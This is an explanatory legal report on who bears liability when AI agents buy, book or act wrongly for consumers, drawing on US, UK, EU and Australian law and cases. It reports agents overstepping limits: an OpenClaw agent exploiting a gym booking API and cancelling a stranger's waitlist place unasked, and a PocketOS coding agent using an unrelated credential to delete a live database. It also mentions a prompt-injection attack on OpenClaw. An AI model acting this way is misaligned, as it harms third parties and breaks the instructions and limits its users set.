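# Legal exposure of ordinary users who delegate tasks to AI agents

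## What users hand over to AI agents, and what can go wrong in law

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions towards a goal a person has set, such as making purchases, sending messages or booking travel. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a flight, an agent can buy the ticket. It acts through the person's own accounts, including their email, shop logins and payment cards. If it buys the wrong thing, sends a damaging message or alters a stranger's record, someone bears the loss, and the transaction is in the account holder's name.

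Whether the account holder must also pay, or face prosecution, depends mostly on law that predates AI agents. Judges and legislators developed the rules on contracts, negligence, computer crime and insurance for people who act in person or through other people. These rules differ between the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia.

In this report, the user is the private person who gives the agent its task and access to accounts. The provider is the company that offers the agent to the user, and the model developer is the company that trained the AI model the agent runs on. OpenAI and Meta are both provider and model developer for their own products. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with or harms, such as a shop, a gym or another customer.

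### The agents in use and the accounts they reach

OpenAI launched its Dots consumer agents in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. It also works between conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. The user might have forgotten the assignment by the time the agent acts on it.

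Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched the same month and is free for most people. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) covered the launch on 8 September. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* reports that users can connect it to email, calendars, payments, health services, shopping and smart-home functions.

Both companies require human approval before the riskier actions, but they implement it differently. OpenAI's release notes (2026) describe ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for US customers. Before a Dot pays, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a similar step for a television that has dropped in price, where the Dot will start the refund request "once you approve".

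Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase but carries out tasks that Meta classes as "low-risk" without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says only that sensitive actions "can require" approval. A separate program, Sentinel, checks what Muse tries to do online. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things and puts time limits on both, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. So a user can let Muse read a mailbox without letting it send anything. Muse also keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. That record could become important evidence in a dispute. Meta warns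 that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

Users can also loosen approval settings. By default, OpenAI's desktop app, a separate product from Dots, asks the user before going beyond the working folder or using the internet. OpenAI's *Permission modes* lists two alternatives. Under "auto-review", software checks the agent's requests for extra access in the user's place. Under "full access", the agent can edit any file on the computer and run commands online without approval, and OpenAI warns that this significantly raises the risk of lost or leaked data. A customer who approved a purchase on a screen showing the price may therefore have a very different account to give a judge than a customer of the same company who turned approvals off months earlier and learned of the purchase afterwards.

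OpenClaw leaves even more to the user, who installs it, chooses its model and decides what it may access. The programmer Willison (2026) describes it in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* as a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own device and takes instructions through messaging apps. There may be no provider in the ordinary sense, only a programmer who gave the code away and a developer who sells access to the model.

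Installing OpenClaw securely takes some time and technical skill. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reports that the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed an OpenClaw installation a message containing a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent acted on it immediately. Security specialists call this prompt injection. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the tool and its security were "simply not done yet", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Expert users can run into problems too. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted files of hers after she gave it access to her email.

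### The Melbourne gym case

An OpenClaw errand went wrong in Australia without anyone attacking the system. ABC News, the national broadcaster, reported the story on 10 August 2026 and called the user only "Andrew". Men's Fitness identifies him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the events to 30 April. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* places them in Melbourne, but the entry's text is machine-generated, so the location is not an established fact.

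Bird first asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into popular gym classes. The agent found a weakness in the booking software's API, the interface other programs use to communicate with it, and used the weakness to reserve classes well before the gym opened them for booking. Accounts differ on whether this was weeks or months ahead, and TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) gives both.

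He was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he raised the possibility of moving up. The booking system checked permissions when somebody made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but apparently not when somebody cancelled. The agent cancelled the waitlist spot of the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third. The agent described this to him as a test.

Bird told the agent to undo the removal. The agent replied that it could not add the person back and that they would have to rejoin at the end of the queue (Cyber Daily, *Fitness phreak*, 2026). Bird then had the agent draft an email warning the software company about the flaw, and he read the draft before telling the agent to send it (Paganini, *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*, 2026). The stranger could rejoin the list, but the agent could not restore their first place, so Paganini is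 generous in calling the harm "reversible". A statement from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, also records that the agent could not reverse the removal (ASD, 2026). Gym staff might have been able to restore the place by hand, but no account reports that they did.

Accounts differ on what Bird, the user, asked the agent in his second request. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes a passage in which he asks "if it was possible" to move to the top of the list. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, also reports a question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* instead report that he told the agent to move him up. Cyber Daily reports that he asked it to see if it could find "a better slot". PBS's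 *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* leaves out the second request, as does Bird's own account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, which mentions only class bookings. Bird writes that the bot could cancel other members' reservations but doesn't mention that it had cancelled one.

Bird most likely phrased his request as a question, since it appears that way in the passage Schneier quotes and a question fits the agent's reply about having tested something. The difference would matter in court. A lawyer for the displaced gym-goer could argue that anyone who asks to be moved to the top of a queue accepts that others will move down. Bird's lawyer could answer that asking whether something is possible is not an instruction to do it, least of all by cancelling a stranger's place. Detailed reports of the removal, including those in TechSpot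 and Men's Fitness, agree that Bird never asked for it, which would weigh heavily on whether he committed any offence.

The facts are uncertain because the published evidence consists only of Bird's account and the agent's own messages. Information Age notes that there was considerable public scepticism because his employer sells AI products, and the software company declined to discuss security matters. Still, each step is technically simple, and the legal problem would be the same if the story were invented.

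Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News in remarks reprinted by The Next Web that the law can hold only legal persons liable, and software is not a legal person. According to Paganini, Delaney said those responsible might include the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the model developer and even the operator of the vulnerable system. He called this an unknown area of liability in Australia.

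### Five kinds of exposure

Losing a place on a waitlist does little harm. But if the agent is connected to other accounts, the same sort of errand could cost the user money, or worse. Who the user's legal opponent is would depend on what went wrong.

If an agent books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong week, the user may owe the hotel money under a contract. The dispute would be over whether the agent's booking binds the user. A contract can also harm the user without creating a debt. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

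If the hotel has already charged the card, the user then has to seek a refund from their own bank, which may refuse. Payment rules mainly protect customers against transactions they did not authorise, and the bank can argue that a user who connected a card to an agent authorised the payments it made. Private schemes may help, but only within their terms. OpenAI states that a card used through its Wallet keeps its protections for qualifying disputes, and Muse's payments run through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe that has its own purchase protections.

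A user can owe damages to someone with whom they have no agreement. If an agent tidying a shared folder deletes a neighbour's business records, the neighbour may sue the user for the cost of replacing them. The state can also bring criminal charges, whether or not the victim wants compensation, and a conviction stays on the user's record even if they repay the victim.

An insurer may also refuse a claim. If a user with home or liability insurance passes on a neighbour's demand for payment, the insurer may rely on an exclusion, a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from the policy. The user must then pay the bill. A single event can cause several of these problems. If a self-employed trainer's agent cancels bookings at a rival studio, the studio may sue, the police may investigate and the insurer may refuse to pay.

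In a civil case, a person or company seeks money or a court order from another. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the court can fine or imprison the defendant. In the US, Britain and Australia, a civil claimant must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American lawyers call the civil standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British and Australian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. A user in a common-law country can therefore lose a civil case on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction. The EU has no single civil standard. German courts, for example, require the judge to be convinced of the disputed fact.

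Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a user who was careful has a defence. Strict liability applies regardless of fault. Most contract debts work this way, so a buyer who owes the price must pay it however carefully they set up the purchase. Serious crimes generally require mens rea, a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, but some minor offences, including many speeding offences, do not.

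### Who counts as an ordinary user

An ordinary user here is a private person running an agent for their own affairs, or at most a sole trader. Sole traders are included because a one-person business without a company has no separate legal existence, so its debts are its owner's. Statutes define consumers by the purpose for which they act. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers a person acting "wholly or mainly" outside it, which leaves more room for a freelancer who uses one agent for both groceries and invoices. A person's job does not settle the matter, so a gym class is still a private errand for Bird, who works in AI.

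The EU's AI Act uses a similar test. Its duties for those who use AI systems fall on "deployers", a term that Article 3(4) defines to exclude anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2(10) also exempts natural persons from deployers' obligations, but only where the activity is "purely" personal and non-professional. A parent whose Dot orders school shoes has no duties as a deployer. A sole trader can have them, although the heaviest, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs, apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. That class includes software made for screening job applicants but not an agent that reorders printer paper. The exemption covers only the Act's own duties, so it is no defence to a claim for payment, a negligence suit or a prosecution under national law.

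The household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, covers a natural person's "purely personal or household activity". The UK's version of the GDPR keeps this exemption. Recital 18 gives private correspondence and address books as examples, and adds that companies supplying the tools for such activities are still bound by the regulation. The Court of Justice has interpreted the same exemption narrowly in cases under the earlier Data Protection Directive. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish volunteer had put details about her colleagues on a web page, and the court held that publishing to an unlimited audience was not a private matter. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner lost the exemption because his security camera also filmed the public street. Neither judgment deals with software that accesses a stranger's booking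 record while carrying out a household errand.

Some uses that providers advertise are close to the limit of the household exemption or outside it. OpenAI's examples from "everyday life" include a Dot that rearranges shifts for a volunteer event, and another that helps build a website for a side business and then keeps looking for leads. Whether the exemption covers the volunteer rota is arguable, but it does not cover a Dot that gathers names and contact details for a business. The user of that Dot becomes a "controller", the person who decides why and how to process the data. The user needs a lawful basis for holding the details, must normally tell the people concerned, and under Article 82 may owe them compensation if a breach of the rules causes them damage.

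## Attribution: when the agent's act counts as the user's act

Anyone who wants a user to pay for what an AI agent did must first persuade a court to treat the agent's act as the user's, a step lawyers call attribution. Software cannot own money or be a defendant, so the court can either attribute the act to a person or company or leave the loss with whoever suffered it.

European legislators considered a third option, legal personality for the AI system itself, but dropped it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission never proposed one, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems need no legal personality. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), the UK Supreme Court similarly held that a machine cannot be an inventor under the Patents Act, because the Act requires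 a natural person.

Attribution does not by itself make the user liable. A judge can treat an agent's message as the user's own and still find that the user broke no duty by sending it.

### Five legal models and one false statement

Suppose a user tells her agent to find a cheap flight to Lisbon. The airline sells a student fare, and the agent declares on the booking form that she is a full-time student. She isn't, and she never saw the form. The ticket costs $150 less than it should have. The airline finds out before departure and wants to collect the difference or cancel the ticket.

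If the agent is a tool, the user made the statement herself, as if she had typed it. American and English law generally let a party undo a contract that a material false statement led it to make, even if the other side acted innocently, so the airline could probably cancel. The airline could not show fraud, which requires that she knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes a contracting party pay damages for a false statement unless that party proves they reasonably believed it, and a user can hardly have believed a statement she never saw.

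A different argument, from agency law, treats the agent as a representative whose acts bind the user, as principal, if they fall within its authority. Actual authority is the power the principal has given, expressly or by implication. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates implied authority with an office assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks FedEx at $150 over services at $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant could reasonably believe the instruction covered it. By the same test, "find a cheap flight" covers the choice of airline and departure time, but no reasonable assistant would think it covered lying about the boss's occupation.

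The airline could respond by claiming apparent authority, which exists when a principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that a representative has authority to act for her. It might argue that a user who connects an agent to her airline account presents it as able to fill in forms for her. This argument works only if the airline knew about the agent. If it saw an ordinary login, it thought it was dealing with the customer and had no belief about a representative. Where apparent authority exists, American law can make a principal liable for a representative's deception as well as for the contract, so this model exposes the user to a new risk even though it also gives her a defence.

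The employment model is harsher on the user. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A booking clerk who lies to an airline to save the firm money will usually make the firm liable. If this model applied to the Lisbon flight, the user would be liable for a fraud she neither ordered nor knew about.

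Vicarious liability requires an employee who has personally committed a wrong, and fraud requires knowledge. To hold a user vicariously liable for an AI agent's fraud, a court would first have to decide that a program can know a statement is false. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should ascribe intentions to AI programs. Desai and Riedl object that such language leads readers to credit software with human capacities. Vicarious liability also depends on the relationship between the parties, and subscribing to an AI app does not look much like employment or anything close to it. The UK Supreme Court accepts relationships "akin to employment", while the High Court of Australia, in a 2024 case about a diocese and its priest, refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employment.

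Users would do best if courts treated the agent as an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofer is usually not liable when the roofer injures a passer-by, unless she chose someone obviously incompetent or the law puts the duty on her personally. Software cannot be a contractor, so the provider would have to be the contractor instead. On this view, the user hired OpenAI or Meta to do the task, and the airline should take up the false statement with that company. But the rule mostly concerns damages for wrongs, and it would not stop the airline from cancelling a ticket it sold based on false information. It also would not help someone who installed OpenClaw on their own device, because that person has hired nobody.

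In the comparisons with animals and lent cars, liability is based on the owner's own decision to keep the animal or lend the car. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a dog's keeper can be strictly liable for harm that results from a dangerous trait the keeper knew about. In the US, a car owner may be liable for negligent entrustment if she lends the car to a driver she knows or should know is unfit. For the Lisbon flight, the equivalent issue is what the user knew about her agent. If she had found that it had made up a loyalty-card number the month before, and still let it act without her approval, the airline would have a much better case. However, these rules developed for injuries and property damage, and courts may hesitate to apply them to a fare difference.

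### The Restatement's position on computer programs

American legal authority favours the tool model. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, sets out the country's judge-made agency law. Courts often follow it, although it does not bind them. Under an official comment to section 1.04, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be a principal or an agent in the legal sense. A malfunction has the same legal consequences for that person as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user expected it.

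The drafters wrote the comment long before language models could book flights, and they described programs as instruments only "at present". A court could use that phrase to depart from the comment. So far the trend is the other way. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated an AI agent as a tool and not a person in a dispute over computer access.

The comment does not make users liable for everything that goes wrong. Treating the AI agent as an instrument means that the ordinary test of reasonable care applies to claims for damage. If someone's lawnmower throws a stone through a neighbour's window, for example, whether they must pay usually depends on how carefully they mowed.

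The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal statute on electronic signatures, uses the term "electronic agent". Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers a computer program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. The term can mislead because such a program is closer to a vending machine than to a representative. Under the Act, nobody can defeat a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A customer whose AI agent books a flight therefore cannot escape the contract solely because no human looked at the booking form. But the Act does not define when an action is attributable, and Baker McKenzie reads it as leaving that decision to the courts.

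### The case for agency law, and what software lacks

Some scholars would like courts to go further and apply agency law to AI agents. Desai and Riedl quote Jonathan Zittrain, who has urged society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. The idea has practical appeal because judges have centuries of experience with people who received incomplete instructions, and because agency law protects strangers as well as the person who delegated. It would give the airline a rule for which messages it can rely on, and it would limit what the user must answer for.

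Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, also draw on agency law, but only by analogy. They call it "a mistake to equate a software agent to a human agent". They use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve. To limit what an agent can do, they look mainly to APIs, since a company that runs an API decides which requests from other programs to accept. To deal with conflicts of interest, they want developers to train models to follow something like a human representative's duty of loyalty. They also propose that an agent explain its plan before it acts, so that the user can catch mistakes.

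Desai and Riedl argue that these technical limits may be stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents. The Melbourne gym incident gives reason to doubt this, because the API itself was the weak point. An API restrains an agent only as well as the company behind the API has programmed it, and the user has no say in that.

An agent that explains its plan in advance would probably prevent more harm, but the explanation could also change the user's legal position. If a user who is not a student approves a plan to book a flight to Lisbon that includes "declare student status", she knew about the false statement. The airline could then accuse her of fraud, which it could not do while she was ignorant. A user who approves plans without reading them would have to persuade a court that she had not noticed.

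Agency law is hard to apply directly to AI agents because it requires both sides to consent. Under the Restatement, the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A program that outputs "I'll book that for you" has not taken on any obligation. Someone who favors applying agency law to software could reply that the consent requirement exists largely to protect people from duties they never accepted, and that software needs no such protection. That reply has some force, but it is more a reason for legislators to write a new rule than a reason to think the old one already applies.

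An AI agent's lack of assets matters more to users. When a human representative exceeds their authority, the principal may escape the contract, but the third party can normally sue the representative for claiming authority they did not have. If the Lisbon user escaped because her agent had gone beyond its instructions, the airline could recover nothing from the program, which owns nothing, and its only other target might be a provider with which it has no contract. That would give a judge a strong practical reason to reject her defence.

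She would also lose one of the main benefits of being a principal. Human agents owe their principals loyalty and care, and, as Desai and Riedl note, a principal can sue a disloyal agent to recover money and sometimes punitive damages. The user would still have a principal's obligations to third parties, but she would recover nothing by suing software.

The agent may also be following instructions from its developer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent whose developer has given it instructions, which the user never sees, to favour shops that share their revenue. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls such developers "shadow principals" and proposes extending existing duties of loyalty to account for them. Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors would place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily making them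 legal persons, and would have developers design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal acts. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, needs only modest adjustment. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad weld in a bicycle frame.

Lee's and Herbosch's proposals would help users most, because each points towards a company that could pay. O'Keefe's might prevent the false student declaration, but if the agent made it anyway, a duty on software that owns nothing would not compensate anyone. All three are academic proposals that no court has to follow.

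### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to treat software as legally separate from the company behind it, in a small-claims dispute in British Columbia. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

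In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Many accounts attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's description of what the argument implied. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether on a static page or in a chat window.

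Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust one part of the website without checking another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

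The lawyer Barry Sookman described *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools (Sookman, 2024). It is also a weak precedent, because a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind courts in Canada or elsewhere. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, which did not file the contract terms it relied on.

A consumer's agent differs from Air Canada's chatbot in ways that would matter in court. Air Canada used the chatbot to give the public information about its own fares on a website it controlled. The Lisbon user has an agent that another company built, and she cannot inspect or correct how it works. Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, and it is far from clear that a customer owes an airline a similar duty. Passengers must largely trust what an airline tells them about its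 fares, whereas an airline can ask for a student card before it issues the ticket. In Australia, the general ban on misleading conduct in section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law applies only "in trade or commerce", so it covers an airline's chatbot but usually not a private traveller's booking.

One difference hurts the user, who knows better than anyone whether she is a student and could have told the agent. Even then, *Moffatt* mainly suggests that a court would reject the argument "my agent did it, not me". The airline would still need to prove the rest of its claim.

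### California's AB 316

California has rejected that argument by statute. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) records that AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code with effect from 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it covers an agent that fills in booking forms.

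This wording covers people who merely use AI. The section has no exception for private persons and no minimum business size. A private defendant could cite Krell's own explanation, in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which refers to "companies benefiting from the use of AI". But the same document describes the bill as tying AI outputs to "developers or users", and courts rarely read an unwritten exception into a plain word like "used".

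The defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still show that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. Legislators added these protections after the state's Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in June 2025. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read the earlier version as excluding any evidence about the AI system. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025)). TechNet also warned that the bill would create strict liability, but the final text does not support that reading, since a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove a lack of reasonable care.

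Separating the banned argument from the permitted ones will be harder. Suppose the Melbourne events had happened in California and the displaced gym-goer had sued Andrew Bird, the user. Bird could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but he could argue that no ordinary user would have foreseen an agent exploiting a missing permission check, and that the booking company was at fault for leaving the check out. Both arguments require him to describe what the agent did without being told to. According to the legislature's analysis, the bill is meant to bar the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the enacted text expressly preserves evidence of foreseeability. A court should follow the text, so users will probably keep the argument if they present it as a point about what they could have expected.

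The section may not affect contract disputes much. It refers to "harm", and the legislature's examples are wrongs such as defamation and medical malpractice. An airline that only wants the correct fare might not be alleging harm in that sense. The section also does not apply to prosecutions, because it concerns actions that a plaintiff brings.

AB 316 also removes a defence that may never have existed and would probably have failed for most Californian users. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried.

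### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, later made the same point about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he objected to language that makes software sound like a person because companies can use it to avoid responsibility. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

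His remarks were aimed at companies. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, so a private person booking a holiday faces little risk from it, though a sole trader whose agent sends customers false advertising might face more. The remarks also have no legal force because, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, no rule, statute or court decision backs them.

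Ferguson's example also covers only the easy case, in which the tool does what someone told it to do. Brinsa describes a harder case from April 2026, involving a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent had been given written safety rules. When it ran into a problem with its login details, it found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access the credential gave it. A private user can easily create the same mismatch between instructions and access by telling an agent not to spend money while leaving a payment card connected. If the agent then bought something, the user could truthfully say that she forbade the purchase, and the shop could answer that she had given the agent the means to make it.

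Records would often decide such a dispute. Brinsa reports Ferguson's claim that, when AI companies had blamed systems for escaping control, audit trails later showed that the systems had been following instructions. A log can also help a user. In the gym case, a complete record of the conversation would be Bird's best evidence that he never asked for the removal. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require consumer agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user and to keep records of what they do. Until such a law passes, the evidence available to a user depends largely on what the provider's product saves.

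## Authority to buy and to pay: purchases the user did not want

A user asks her agent to buy an espresso machine for no more than $300. The agent misreads a bundle offer and orders a machine that costs $1,900. It places the order through her account with the shop and pays with a card she connected months ago. The shop does not know about the limit and ships the machine.

She may have a dispute with the shop about whether she agreed to buy the machine, and another with her bank about whether she authorised the payment. Different laws govern the two disputes, and she can win one and lose the other. If the bank refunds her but the contract is binding, the shop can still claim the price from her. If the contract is not binding, the shop owes her a refund even if the bank was right to pay.

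### Whether she has a contract with the shop

Every American state except New York has enacted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, a program can make a contract with a person, and two programs can make one "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A purchase made by software is therefore not void merely because nobody on either side looked at the price.

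Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which the drafters equate with a tool. The federal E-SIGN Act, by contrast, does not define when an action is attributable. Judges often follow the comments, though they don't have to. The drafters also expected that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

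The user would naturally reply that the agent had no authority to spend more than $300. That would be a serious argument if the agent were a human representative, whose actual authority is limited by the user's instructions. It is much weaker if the agent is a tool, since a tool has no authority to exceed. The shop also saw only a regular customer logging in and placing an order.

The Act's one remedy for mistakes, in section 10, lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's software and the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly tell the other side about the error, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The parties can't exclude this right by contract.

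This rule suits someone who types 100 when they mean 10. The section covers an error "made by the individual", but in the espresso case the agent made the error. The user's lawyer could argue that if the shop treats the agent's order as hers because the agent is her tool, it must treat the agent's error as hers too. Even a judge who accepted this would probably rule against her, because most shops show a confirmation page before they take payment. The official comments treat such a page as an adequate chance to correct an error, and the agent clicked through it.

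### Mistakes the shop should have noticed

Where section 10 gives no relief, the ordinary law of mistake applies. In most common-law countries, one side's mistake does not undo a contract unless the other side knew of it or, in some places, should have known. This test is hard to apply when the other side is also software. The leading case on this is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

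B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program that set prices from market data, with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if the data ran out. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the data. Quoine's software, which was closing out the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, bought ether for them from B2C2 at the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

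Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer who had written B2C2's software and asked whether he had known or foreseen that someone would accept the fallback price only by mistake, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They found that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 and had no such plan. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won the case.

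The espresso shop would win more easily, because it sold a $1,900 machine at its normal price and nothing about the order looked odd. The user would have a better case against a shop whose programmers had written code to recognise AI agents and quote them inflated prices, since those programmers would have known that it overcharged agents.

*Quoine* binds courts only in Singapore, and its reasoning depends on B2C2's software being deterministic. The program always produced the same output from the same input, and its author could foresee what it would do. Programmers often can't foresee what an AI agent will do. Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His test is easier to apply to an AI agent because it doesn't depend on what the programmer had in mind.

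The United Nations' commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, has since drafted a rule closer to Mance's. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation, has no force until a country enacts it. It attributes the action of an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

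A user might well fail the first half of this test, because providers warn that their agents make mistakes, and that makes a mistake hard to call unexpected. She would certainly fail the second half if the shop had received an ordinary order. But a shop that received an order for 190 espresso machines from a private address should have suspected that something was wrong.

### Sending the machine back

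In the EU she may not need any of these arguments. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys goods online can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The buyer usually pays to send the goods back, and the shop can deduct money if she has used the machine more than was necessary to test it. Since June 2026 traders have had to offer a withdrawal function on their websites. The UK has a similar 14-day right under its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013.

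The right is well suited to an agent's unwanted purchases because the buyer doesn't have to prove what she told the agent. But it does not cover goods made to order or much of what people ask agents to book, such as flights, hotel rooms for particular dates and concert tickets. A user whose agent buys the wrong flight has to argue mistake or rely on the airline's fare rules.

American law has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at the buyer's home and some other sales away from a shop, but not ordinary online purchases. Australian law gives no general right to return an online purchase because the buyer has changed her mind. In both countries the result often depends on the shop's returns policy, so an unwanted purchase may cost the user anything from the postage to the full price.

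European consumer law also assumes that a person is reading the screen. A trader must give certain information before the sale and label the final button so that the buyer knows a click means payment. An agent can process all of this without showing any of it to the user. Early in 2026 the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*, which called purchases by AI agents the "blind spot" of the political debate about consumer law and said EU law should become "agent-ready". CERRE has since published a separate paper on the subject, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*.

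### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission responded on 11 November with its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of it concerns manipulative website design, influencers, addictive products and similar practices. Three articles deal with software that makes contracts for consumers, and the Irish law firm William Fry explains them in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

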